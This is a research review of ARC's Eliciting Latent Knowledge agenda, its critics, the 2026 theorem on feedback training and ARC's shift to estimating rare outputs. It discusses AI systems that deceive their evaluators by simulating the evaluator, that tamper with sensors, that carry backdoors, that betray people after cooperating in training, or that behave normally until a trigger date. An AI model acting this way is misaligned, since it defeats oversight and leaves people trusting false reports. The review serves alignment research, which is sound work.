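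- **Robbers who tamper.** Suppose the robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends all of them. Without half of its actions, some cameras would show false pictures and others would not, so the test would reject an honest defence. Matolcsi reported that ARC had no solution to this.

Matolcsi also shared Filan's worry that an AI that always seeks power might betray people for the same reason it had cooperated in training. He added that the AI might already have made small, unnoticed attempts at subversion, so the betrayal would not be entirely new. He never understood why ARC believed that some definition of "the same reason" must catch the betrayal without causing too many false alarms.

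### Impossible, or not yet possible?

Only one of these obstacles is a theorem. Given the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in arbitrary circuits by examining the finished circuit, so a strategy that relies only on this examination can't be a worst-case solution to the backdoor problem. The theorem doesn't cover a defender who watches the training.

Other objections are counterexamples to particular proposals. The example of the robber who tampers with the cameras shows that the test of leaving out actions can reject an honest plan. The nanobot defence shows that novelty alone is a poor sign of tampering, which ARC already accepted. The chess example comes closer to an argument that a task is impossible in the worst case, and Matolcsi called the task clearly infeasible. But he bases this on being unable to imagine the correspondence, not on a proof that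 none exists. None of these objections rules out a different way of using explanations.

The Fermat test illustrates how telling mechanisms apart might be impossible, but it doesn't prove that it is. A real counterexample would need two clearly different mechanisms and a reason to think that no efficient program can distinguish them. Christiano had neither such a pair nor a definition precise enough to make the claim provable. Similarly, the Hadamard conjecture might lack a simple explanation, but nobody has shown that it does.

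Nobody knew a method for overcoming the remaining obstacles, which include empirical regularities, the budget, outside tools, other agents' goals and the boundary between normal and abnormal reasons. Matolcsi said that a few of his concerns were that something might be theoretically impossible, but most were that the plan was extremely ambitious and that ARC had "close to nothing" so far. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan from outside ARC, likewise treats anomaly detection as an open problem that might be tractable, and proposes mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would be progress. These gaps are good reasons to doubt that ARC will finish in time, but much weaker evidence that no worst-case solution exists.

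## The case that no training method can succeed, or that success would not be enough

Matolcsi's objections concern attempts to solve ELK through explanations of a model's behaviour. Two other criticisms apply whichever route people take. In July 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, that work on ELK avoids the problem he expects to be fatal. In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest AI. Soares did not say that an honest reporter is impossible, and the theorem has no bearing on how much one would help.

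### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to carry over quickly to many new areas, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He calls this the *sharp left turn* and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors drives that led them to have children. Then people began to build up knowledge through culture, far faster than genes can change, and used some of it to invent birth control.

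He applied this to a plan in which developers train a reporter alongside the AI, learn from it when the AI starts to contemplate deception, and train the deception away. He put the plan in the mouth of an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on holiday when he last tried to understand ELK, and warned that he was probably getting some of the proposals wrong. As he saw it, the plan assumes that gradient descent can decode any intelligence it can create. He had three objections:

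1. After the turn, the AI may gain most of its new abilities by some means other than gradient descent, as people gain theirs from textbooks. Developers who catch a bad thought may then have no quick way to train it out.
2. The AI may develop concepts that the reporter can't read. Imagine scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learning to decode what they see. When one species invents language and abstract mathematics, the scanner will be little help in following its thoughts about topology.
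3. If the reporter does keep up, it can decode an alien mind, so it must be very capable itself. It has then probably gone through a sharp left turn of its own, and the developers need some reason to think that it still reports accurately.

The last two points form a dilemma. A reporter that can't keep up with the AI is useless, but developers can't trust one that can unless they have already solved the problem they wanted it to solve.

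Soares doubts that honesty is an easier target than any other. He thinks we have basically no idea how to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond and sticks to that goal as it grows more capable. An AI that sticks to telling the truth needs the same kind of control, and truth is harder to define than diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Whether an answer is truthful depends on what the listener understands, which translations of the AI's concepts would be manipulative, and what the AI may leave out.

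He would therefore regard an AI that predictably answers its operators' questions truthfully as an enormous advance, but he thinks it would not be enough. If truth-telling is a goal the AI pursues, its developers also have to make it *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, and he expects human extinction if they fail.

So Soares's argument is compatible with a worst-case solution existing. He counted ELK among at least nine approaches that either assume the key problems away or hope to avoid them. He also said he was pessimistic mainly because so few people were working on the central problem, which he considered only normally hard.

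Part of Soares's criticism looks misplaced given ARC's worst-case standard. Elsewhere in the same post, he praised a research programme called natural abstractions because it tries to identify an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in how the AI represents the world. ARC had described a similar problem as the core difficulty of ELK, and under its standard it doesn't count a training strategy as a solution if it fails under a severe ontology mismatch. Soares's objections apply better to people who would train a reporter on present systems and hope that it keeps working.

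### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered at length in the comments under Soares's post. He agreed that an AI could gain abilities in ways other than gradient descent, and described four that ARC often thought about:

- The AI may run a search of its own, for example for hypotheses that fit its data. Training would have to reward it for keeping this search aligned, and an aligned search would have to be almost as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Christiano thought that ARC's ideas would meet the first requirement if they worked at all. He found the second hard to discuss without a finished method but knew of no reason why it should be impossible.
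- Patterns of thought may compete inside the AI, and those that are best at gaining influence may take over although nobody selected them. Ideas can spread through human culture in the same way and override what people want. Developers might prevent this by training the AI to search deliberately, and more powerfully than the competition does. He called this tough but not obviously impossible.
- The AI may choose how to think. If it has been aligned so far, it should try to think in ways that keep it aligned.
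- The AI may invent new algorithms that bring alignment problems of their own. An aligned AI would want to solve these, as later human researchers would.

The last two answers depend on alignment having worked until then. They explain how an aligned AI might stay aligned as it becomes more capable, but they will not reassure someone who expects alignment to fail at exactly that point.

Christiano answered the worry that the AI's concepts might become unreadable by saying that ARC usually considers one step of gradient descent at a time. ARC assumes the reporter was honest before the step and asks how to find an honest one afterwards. He thought Soares had said little more than that ELK might not be solvable. He asked for a particular computation an AI might be running, so that they could check whether the reporter would lose track of it. He saw no fatal obstacle in the cases he could describe.

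ARC had already described a case like Soares's. In its counterexample to growing the reporter along with the predictor, the predictor suddenly acquires a second way of representing the world. This defeats that proposal, though perhaps not every other strategy. So at least some of Soares's concern can be treated as an ordinary test case in ARC's game.

Christiano also anticipated the response that people can only describe examples they understand, whereas a real AI's thinking may be beyond them. He suggested taking facts about reasoning that people happen to have discovered and asking whether a method would work if they had not. Five months later, ARC published an example of this kind, in which people know only the Fermat test for primes.

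In another comment, someone on ARC's side conceded more, describing ELK as an ingredient of *outer alignment*, which means rewarding an AI for what people really want. To the commenter, the sharp left turn seemed to be mostly a problem of *inner alignment*, which means getting the AI to adopt the goal that training rewards. The commenter added that ARC did not plan to rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. On this account, Soares was right that ELK alone would not deal with the turn, but ARC had never expected it to.

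### What they still disagreed about

Much of this argument depends on whether the turn will happen. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented under Soares's post that he thought it unlikely. He did not find the comparison with evolution compelling, because nobody was trying to make humans care about spreading their genes, whereas developers will at least try to shape an AI's goals. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Soares said that, on his view, people should not expect much more warning than they already had. Good behaviour by language models before the turn would therefore not count strongly against his view.

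They also disagreed about how to handle a danger that nobody can yet describe precisely. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, objected that making the problem concrete might be the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on failures they can spell out would keep missing it. Christiano replied with an imaginary cryptographer who wants to stop attackers from intercepting messages, and a sceptic who tells her that the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thought the cryptographer had the better approach, because people usually learn about a deep problem from particular instances of it. Wentworth basically accepted this. Christiano admitted that ARC's method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail and nobody could turn that argument into a concrete story, but he had not seen such an argument.

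One reader did offer a concrete story, in which developers freeze a language model's weights, give it a goal and let it keep notes. The model writes down hypotheses, tests them and records the results, perhaps in its own cipher. It also learns which notes help it think better. The whole system could become far more capable without further training, and outpace a reporter whose weights are also frozen.

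ARC usually considers one training step at a time, which does not cover this case because training has ended. However, the model still has to understand its notes to use them, so a reporter that could translate whatever the model represents would not need retraining. But the developers trained the reporter before any of the notes existed, so answering Soares's argument would require the reporter to generalise beyond its training, which ELK already required.

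Neither Soares nor Christiano showed that the other was wrong. Soares gave reasons to expect that a reporter built for today's systems would fail later, but he did not argue that every training strategy must fail. Christiano had no strategy that handled his own four cases, though he gave reasons to keep looking for one.

### The problem as a diagram

The theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 starts from an ordinary difficulty with feedback and does not require a sudden jump in ability. They state the difficulty exactly using *causal influence diagrams*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides.

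Take the AI that judges whether computer code is correct. A simple diagram needs these variables:

- *Y*, a circle, is whether the code is really correct.
- *D*, a square, is the AI's verdict. An arrow runs to it from the text of the code, which the AI reads.
- *E* is the verdict of the evaluator, here a human engineer.
- *U*, a diamond, is the reward. It is 1 if *D* matches *E*, and 0 otherwise.

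If the engineer can see directly whether the code is correct, there is an arrow from *Y* to *E*. If the flaws are too subtle to see, that arrow is missing and the engineer has to guess. Neither case has an arrow directly from *Y* to *U*, so the truth affects the reward only through what the engineer thinks.

A change of circumstances alters how some of the variables behave, for example when ordinary code is replaced by code written to hide its flaws. The researchers define an agent as a rule that assigns a behaviour to every such change. An agent is *robustly capable* if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward in every case. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Given the information that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, a robustly capable AI estimates the wind from the other instruments instead of continuing to report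 "no wind".

### Honest and truthful answers

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess, which means that for every other possible answer *y*′

P(*Y* = *y*, given what the agent sees) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′, given what the agent sees)

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world.

Honesty and truthfulness can differ. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and he repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes, so he honestly but mistakenly overrules a correct call.

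The researchers prove that the difference disappears, in almost all environments of a certain kind, for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations leave only one possible answer. The text of a program, for instance, settles whether the program is correct. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent close to optimal under every change of circumstances must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. In a perfect model, the right answer has probability 1. If the agent's probabilities are off by less than one-half, it gives the right answer a probability above one-half, so its best guess is right.

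This result is encouraging because developers can sometimes check what is true, even though they usually can't see what an AI believes. If they reward true answers, an agent does best by reporting its best guess. Similarly, the referee has an incentive to make honest calls if he is paid for each call that an infallible video review confirms.

Economists have long known ways to get people to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, everyone does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But bidders come to an auction with their own goals, and the winner receives the object. Solving ELK requires training that shapes the AI's goals so that it will answer honestly later, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

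### If the evaluator makes mistakes in training

Friedl and colleagues first prove that if evaluators make *learnable* mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an *evaluation simulator*, their more general version of ARC's human simulator, and is therefore dishonest. Mistakes are learnable if, at least once, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth.

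The invented figures below show why only some mistakes matter. Suppose that the training data include 100 programs with the same kind of flaw.

| How the engineer judges the 100 flawed programs | Reward for the honest agent | Reward for the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 100 | 100 |
| Means to reject all of them but presses the wrong button 5 times at random | 95 | 95 |
| Does not know this kind of flaw and approves 90 | 10 | 90 |

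In the second row nobody can predict the slips, so "flawed" is the best answer for both agents. In the third row the engineer's ignorance is predictable, so an agent seeking the highest reward has to say "correct".

The theorem describes an ideal agent that never gives up any reward, and under its definition of honesty, a single dishonest answer is enough to fail. If only 10 labels in a million were predictably wrong, an agent that always answered honestly would lose 0.001% of its reward. A loss that small might well have no effect on what a real network learns. For real systems, the theorem therefore shows the direction of the training pressure but not its strength.

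### If the evaluator makes none

The more important result is about perfect labels. Suppose that the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose also that the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training data, which means that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Then it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof by Friedl and colleagues runs as follows:

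1. Define two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so exactly the same behaviour is best for both goals.
3. Take an agent that is perfect at saying what the evaluator believes, in all circumstances. In training it is also perfect at saying what is true, so it is one of the agents that the strategy might produce.
4. In circumstances where the evaluator would be wrong, this agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes.

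The researchers derive this from a lemma about training in general. Whenever two goals call for the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere, an indifferent strategy may produce an agent that keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues the wrong goal. Soares expects something similar to happen by default, while the lemma shows only that nothing rules it out. The researchers say their results also apply to systems that only answer questions.

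### What the theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues say in their abstract that no strategy based on feedback can be certain to produce an honest agent if it depends only on how the agent behaves. Their proof covers only "indifferent" strategies, those that might produce any robustly capable agent, and shows that such a strategy might produce a simulator. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether a strategy is indifferent. If honest agents were simpler than simulators, and developers knew that training reliably finds the simpler of two equally good agents, a strategy could use only feedback on behaviour and still not be indifferent. Some optimists about ELK hope for something like this when they expect honesty on easy questions to carry over to hard ones.

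Strategies that look inside the model can also escape the theorem. Two agents may give the same answers in training although only one of them works out whether the code is correct and reports the result. A method that could detect this difference would provide a basis for choosing the honest agent. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a method will work, and ARC found counterexamples to several penalties that depended on the predictor's internal values. A strategy that reads the internals but can't tell the two agents apart is still indifferent between them.

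The theorem also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a simulator. It would hold whether this happened half the time or once in a billion runs. ARC would reject the strategy in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a developer who needed only good odds.

The conclusion will be familiar to readers of ARC's 2021 report, in which Christiano and colleagues pointed out that both reporters fit perfect labels and that predictable mistakes favour the human simulator. Scott Alexander made the point more casually in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, writing that an AI trained on correct answers has no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner believes, and might as well flip a coin. ARC found separate counterexamples for labels from a well-informed operator and labels from people with AI help. The theorem covers both, along with any other source of labels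 that would be wrong somewhere outside training, as long as nothing else about the strategy favours honesty.

In another respect, ARC's informal case went further than the theorem. The theorem shows that training might produce a simulator. ARC also gave reasons why training might favour one, since an honest translation could become longer and slower than a model of a human as the predictor grows. Those reasons apply to strategies that penalise length or running time, which the theorem does not cover because they are not indifferent.

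The largest omission is ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI share variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. A method that avoided the theorem by reading the AI's beliefs directly might work only because those beliefs are already in human terms. Friedl and colleagues themselves ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model of the world. ARC excludes the most extreme of these cases by requiring that the AI understand the question.

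## ARC's move from eliciting knowledge to predicting behaviour, 2024 to 2026

Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the model, and ARC has kept working on those. But between 2024 and 2026, ARC's immediate goal changed from finding out what a model knows to predicting what it will do.

In October 2024, ELK was still central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of this work as addressing either ELK or *alignment robustness*, which means that an AI keeps trying to do what its operators want even on inputs unlike those in its training. ARC hoped that heuristic explanations would help with both problems. For ELK, they would show when an abnormal mechanism had produced a model's report, and ARC still considered mechanistic anomaly detection the most promising way to do this. For robustness,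 they would support *low probability estimation*, which means estimating how often a model would produce an output too rare to appear in random samples.

ARC thought that solving ELK could also help with robustness. It gave low probability estimation no role in solving ELK.

### Why sampling misses rare outputs

If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, developers who test it on a million random inputs have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing even one catastrophe. If they see none, they estimate the probability as zero, just as they would if the true figure were one in 10²⁰. If they see one, they estimate it as one in a million, a thousand times too high. Yet over ten billion answers in use, the model would behave catastrophically about ten times.

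Rare inputs can also become common. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that attackers deliberately look for such inputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

An estimator that uses the model's structure could need far fewer runs. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a program that checks for catastrophes raises the alarm only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If we can tell from the structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three separately takes roughly three million samples, while waiting for them to occur together would take about 10¹⁸.

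Developers can also search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to misbehave on them, which is called *adversarial training*. But the search would fail if the model misbehaved only when its input contained the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. ARC wants to be able to train out such behaviour anyway. Wu and Hilton give a similar example in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating that hash's probability is easy if the outputs are treated as random.

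If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, developers can train the model to lower it. ARC hoped to select models for which nobody can explain why they would ever behave catastrophically, even hypothetically.

### Four methods on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested low probability estimation on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and choose the next token by scoring all 48,262 possible tokens. The researchers asked how often a particular token would get the highest score if the input came from a known random source. The eight sources included hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, and capital letters after "He screamed:".

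The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source to measure each token's true probability. They then picked 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce a useful estimate.

Two methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a source where the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. For example, if the output appears for 1 in 1,000 of the new inputs, and the inputs that cause it are a million times more common than before, the estimate is one in a billion. The other two used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or scores and uses it to predict cases absent from the sample.

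- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling** raises the probability of each input token according to how much that token tends to increase the target's score. It treats each position in the input separately.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling** takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. This lets it find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
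- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition** splits the model's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that they are independent. It can then combine each first part with each second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A sorting trick avoids having to check them all.
- **Gaussian Logit Difference** measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, and assumes that this gap follows a bell curve.

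Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than always giving the same well-chosen number. Of the two importance sampling methods, Metropolis–Hastings did better on larger models and the token-by-token method did better on smaller ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

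The researchers scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7, and one ten times too high about 1.4, so the formula penalises missed dangers more than false alarms. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The scores therefore show how well the estimates track the truth after correction. Developers worried about a real catastrophe would have no such list of true probabilities to fit.

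Quadratic Logit Decomposition is the method closest to ARC's theory, but it performed worse than methods that search for bad inputs. Wu and Hilton remained interested in it because it extrapolates, which might also work where the search fails. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate, by contrast, amounts to adversarial training, which already exists. They acknowledged that their setting was artificial, since input tokens were independent of each other and developers could block a single dangerous token. Real catastrophes would probably involve long plans.

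Later work has improved the search-based methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a family of scoring rules and a method that breaks a rare event into less rare steps, each conditional on the one before. For instance, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give an event with a probability of one in a billion. Wu and Hilton had noted that an earlier method of this kind, for image models, still had to find inputs that produce the rare output.

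### What an estimator may take for granted

Two of the problems that Matolcsi raised about explanations in general in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also affect low probability estimation: how to decide which facts an explanation may take as given, and how to divide a limited budget for finding explanations. ARC had already listed both as unsolved in its 2024 overview. It also warned that the way people search for an explanation might bias the resulting estimate.

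*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post from the Alignment Research Center, gives a partial answer to the first problem. Its author, Mike, says he doesn't speak for the whole organisation. He thinks it is fine to measure facts about the world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because nothing has optimised the world to fool us. But training may have optimised the model to fool us, so he wants the estimator to derive the model's behaviour from its structure.

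This rule is clear for the inputs a model receives but less clear for what the model has learned. ARC's example from 2024 is the value of a queen relative to a pawn in chess. The rules of chess fully determine this value, so it isn't a fact about the outside world. But there may be no explanation of it beyond the results of many games, even though a chess program's weights will reflect it.

Mike also pointed out that Matolcsi's series and the 2024 overview both predate ARC's recent progress and cover little of what ARC now considers central. That may be true, but the problems still apply to any method that has to explain a trained model.

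### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC chose a more concrete target, which was to derive estimates from a network's structure that are at least as accurate as those from running the network on random inputs, using about the same amount of computation. ARC calls the belief that this is always possible the *matching sampling principle*.

In the formal version, *M* is a type of network and θ is its weights. The network receives a question *c* and a random input *x*. Let *A*(*c*) be its average output over all inputs for that question, and *V*(*c*) the variance of its output. The principle holds that for every type of network there is an estimator *G*, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π about as long as θ or shorter, such that for every error tolerance ε:

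- *G* takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times;
- on average over random questions, E[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − *A*(*c*))²] ≤ ε² × E[*V*(*c*)];
- *G* is *mechanistic*.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples. ARC added the questions because, without them, the network would have only one average output. An explanation could then simply contain the answer.

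ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Mike's version is that a mechanistic estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and an explanation suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its estimate only for the 100 inputs checked, and returns about 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should not extrapolate from the sample before that explanation is found.

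Even such a cautious method can sometimes match sampling. ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation suggests 50%. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is 0.5 percentage points, just small enough to reveal the difference. If the difference comes from gates that share inputs, the explanation can include that fact. If it arises because only the first ten bits matter, the explanation can include that instead, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits. This gives the exact answer with about a tenth as many runs as sampling.

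One reader suggested a narrower term than "random sampling" for the method ARC wants to beat, because better sampling methods exist, such as importance sampling. ARC replied in the comments on *ARC progress update* that a mechanistic estimator should beat those too, because they do well by exploiting structure that the estimator can also exploit. It added that this almost follows from the principle, since the sophisticated sampling method can itself be treated as the network to be explained. ARC has so far only argued for this, and importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

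The principle is also weaker for rare events than it looks. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that always guessing zero gives a tiny squared error when an event is very rare. For a catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion, a million samples give an average squared error of 10⁻¹⁵. A guess of zero gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is 1,000 times smaller, without any understanding of the model. Sampling overtakes it only after a billion samples. To be useful for safety, an estimator would therefore have to do much better than sampling does with the same realistic amount of compute. ARC expects this for trained networks because they contain so much structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

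The basic version also does not specify how to find the explanation. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an "explaining" algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation alongside it, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, producing a model with its explanation would take twice as much computation as training alone. ARC would consider that a small burden if it avoided catastrophe.

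### Which networks ARC can handle

ARC has mostly succeeded with random problems. The table combines its position in late 2025 with the results it published in 2026.

| Problem | Position |
|---|---|
| The chance that a random direction lies on the right side of many random planes | Solved |
| The chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and a related problem about random matrices | Solved |
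| The average output of very wide networks with random weights | Solved, with a proof for some types of network |
| Two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where training sets only the second layer | Substantial progress by late 2025, but no full solution |
| Planes chosen by a learning algorithm | No solution in late 2025 |
| Random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly | No solution in late 2025; ARC expected this to be much harder than wide random networks |
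| Narrow networks, random transformers and fully trained networks | Goals for later work |

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, by Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, describes the methods for the first two rows. The strongest result is for wide random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study the simplest kind of layered network, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. They use cumulant propagation, ARC's method from 2022, to work out an approximate distribution of the values at each layer without running the network on any examples.

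For a network of width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε², while the new method takes time proportional to *n*/ε². Apart from constants, the new method is therefore faster by a factor of *n*. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a fairly small target error. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These networks used ReLU activations, which the proof does not cover.

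Two further results concern safety more directly. The advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer, and the researchers used their estimates to train one network to imitate another random network. This was a first demonstration that one can train against such an estimate.

The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the width, and *K* controls how much detail the method tracks. With *K* = 3 and a width of 256, (*L*/*n*)ᴷ is about 1/260,000 for four layers and 1/64 for 64 layers.

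Training is the larger obstacle. The method works because the relationships among large groups of neurons in a wide random network are weak enough to ignore. Training can make those relationships arbitrarily strong, so ARC does not expect the same method to work even for the two-layer problem in the table. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares ARC's goal to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the "base case", and the "inductive step" would extend the result to trained networks, which ARC expects to be much harder.

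ARC has also invited outsiders to improve its estimates through a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. The contest, too, is about random networks. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reported in August that the first phase had ended.

In all the solved cases, the explanation π is empty because random weights have no special structure to describe. These results show that estimates without samples can be accurate and fast. They don't yet test whether people can find explanations of what a network has learned, which ELK depends on. ARC's first serious attempt at that is the two-layer problem, which requires an explanation that ARC believes it can build up during training.

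### The plan in 2026

In Mike's account, ARC hopes to align a powerful AI in four steps:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it appears in the model.
2. Turn that structure into advice for an estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate something that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

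Developers would not have to wait for an example of catastrophic behaviour. ARC wants to observe training because a finished network could in principle be so scrambled that nobody could analyse it.

The plan needs several things that ARC doesn't have, and Mike is frank about most of them.

| What the plan needs | Mike's view of the work so far |
|---|---|
| Estimators for many kinds of network | Good progress, and each new kind still teaches ARC something important |
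| A way to detect structure and turn it into advice | ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Little concrete work, but ARC now has well-defined technical questions |
| A definition of good behaviour to train towards | The most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection, marked "optional" | Mostly on the back burner |

For the second row, ARC's best guess is that advice should be a compressed description of the network. Mike's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, so a very short program can describe it. But that program takes as long to run as the original training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Mike says good simple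 examples would be a huge win, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

### What became of ELK

Even a perfect estimator of behaviour would not solve ELK. Suppose the vault's catastrophe detector raises the alarm whenever the camera shows an empty pedestal. If the AI always fakes the picture after a theft, the detector never raises the alarm. The estimator will correctly estimate the probability of an alarm as zero, even though the diamond has been stolen.

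ARC recognised in 2025 that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it, and planned to deal with this through anomaly detection. Developers would make the detector robust enough that the AI could fool it only on purpose. They would then explain why the detector normally stays silent, add a second alarm for cases where it stays silent for an unusual reason, and train the model to set off neither. This is essentially the 2022 plan for ELK with a better-defined way of judging explanations. It is the strongest evidence that ARC saw the new goal as a route back to ELK.

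The new goal could also be called a replacement. ARC wants the advice to include every fact the model learns during training. If the model planned to use a chemical that it knew would damage the ozone layer, the estimated probability of catastrophe would take this into account even if no human knew it. Mike says it is "very loosely correct" that ARC would in effect be training a second model that is inherently honest. Such an estimator would use the model's latent knowledge to produce a probability instead of answering people's questions. That might avoid much of the work of translating the model's concepts into human ones, but someone would still have to define a catastrophe in terms the estimator can apply. Mike lists the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as an unsolved technical problem.

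ARC's changing priorities suggest a retreat from ELK. In 2024 ARC treated ELK as one of its two central problems and anomaly detection as the most promising approach to it. In 2025 ARC described its plan for anomaly detection in a footnote. By 2026 Mike was calling anomaly detection optional. He wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he couldn't "even begin to articulate" how it would work, and that he didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues, he added, were still optimistic. He thought that if it did work, it would help distinguish a good world from one that only looks good because someone hacked the cameras.

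*Returning to ARC*, in which Christiano announced his return as executive director, supports the more hopeful reading. He describes the agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of networks and using them to detect and address misalignment, and says it attacks "the core difficulties in alignment head-on".

These statements suggest that predicting behaviour has replaced ELK as ARC's working goal, and that ARC hopes to return to ELK once it has explanations. The change makes sense, since ARC's approach to ELK needs those explanations anyway, and progress in estimating outputs is much easier to measure. ARC has not said that it considers ELK unsolvable, but its recent successes are little evidence that ELK can be solved. They involve networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no knowledge to elicit.

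## The stated odds and the points of disagreement

Since 2021, ARC and its critics have mostly described the chances of solving ELK in words, and the few numbers they have given are for different questions. Two sources from 2023 add to the statements already quoted. One is an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in which Christiano discussed ARC's work. The other is a comment thread on the job advertisement *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, where ARC answered a reader who could not see what its heuristic estimators would be for.

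The last column of the table shows which claim about solvability each statement concerns.

| Date | Who | Number or words | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Christiano and colleagues | Little reason yet to see "an insurmountable obstacle"; "optimistic" about significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards knowing why the problem is hard | A solution exists, and people will find it in time |
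| November 2022 | Christiano, commenting on ARC's plan for anomaly detection | "Very plausible" that no concrete counterexample is possible "because the algorithm actually works" | This strategy works |
| December 2022 | Christiano | 20% that distinct mechanisms can be told apart in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering | An assumption behind this strategy |
| 2023 | ARC, in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* | Designing heuristic estimators is "our key technical risk" | This strategy works |
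| July 2023 | Xu, interviewed by Filan | The most likely outcome is that "we just get nothing" | This strategy works |
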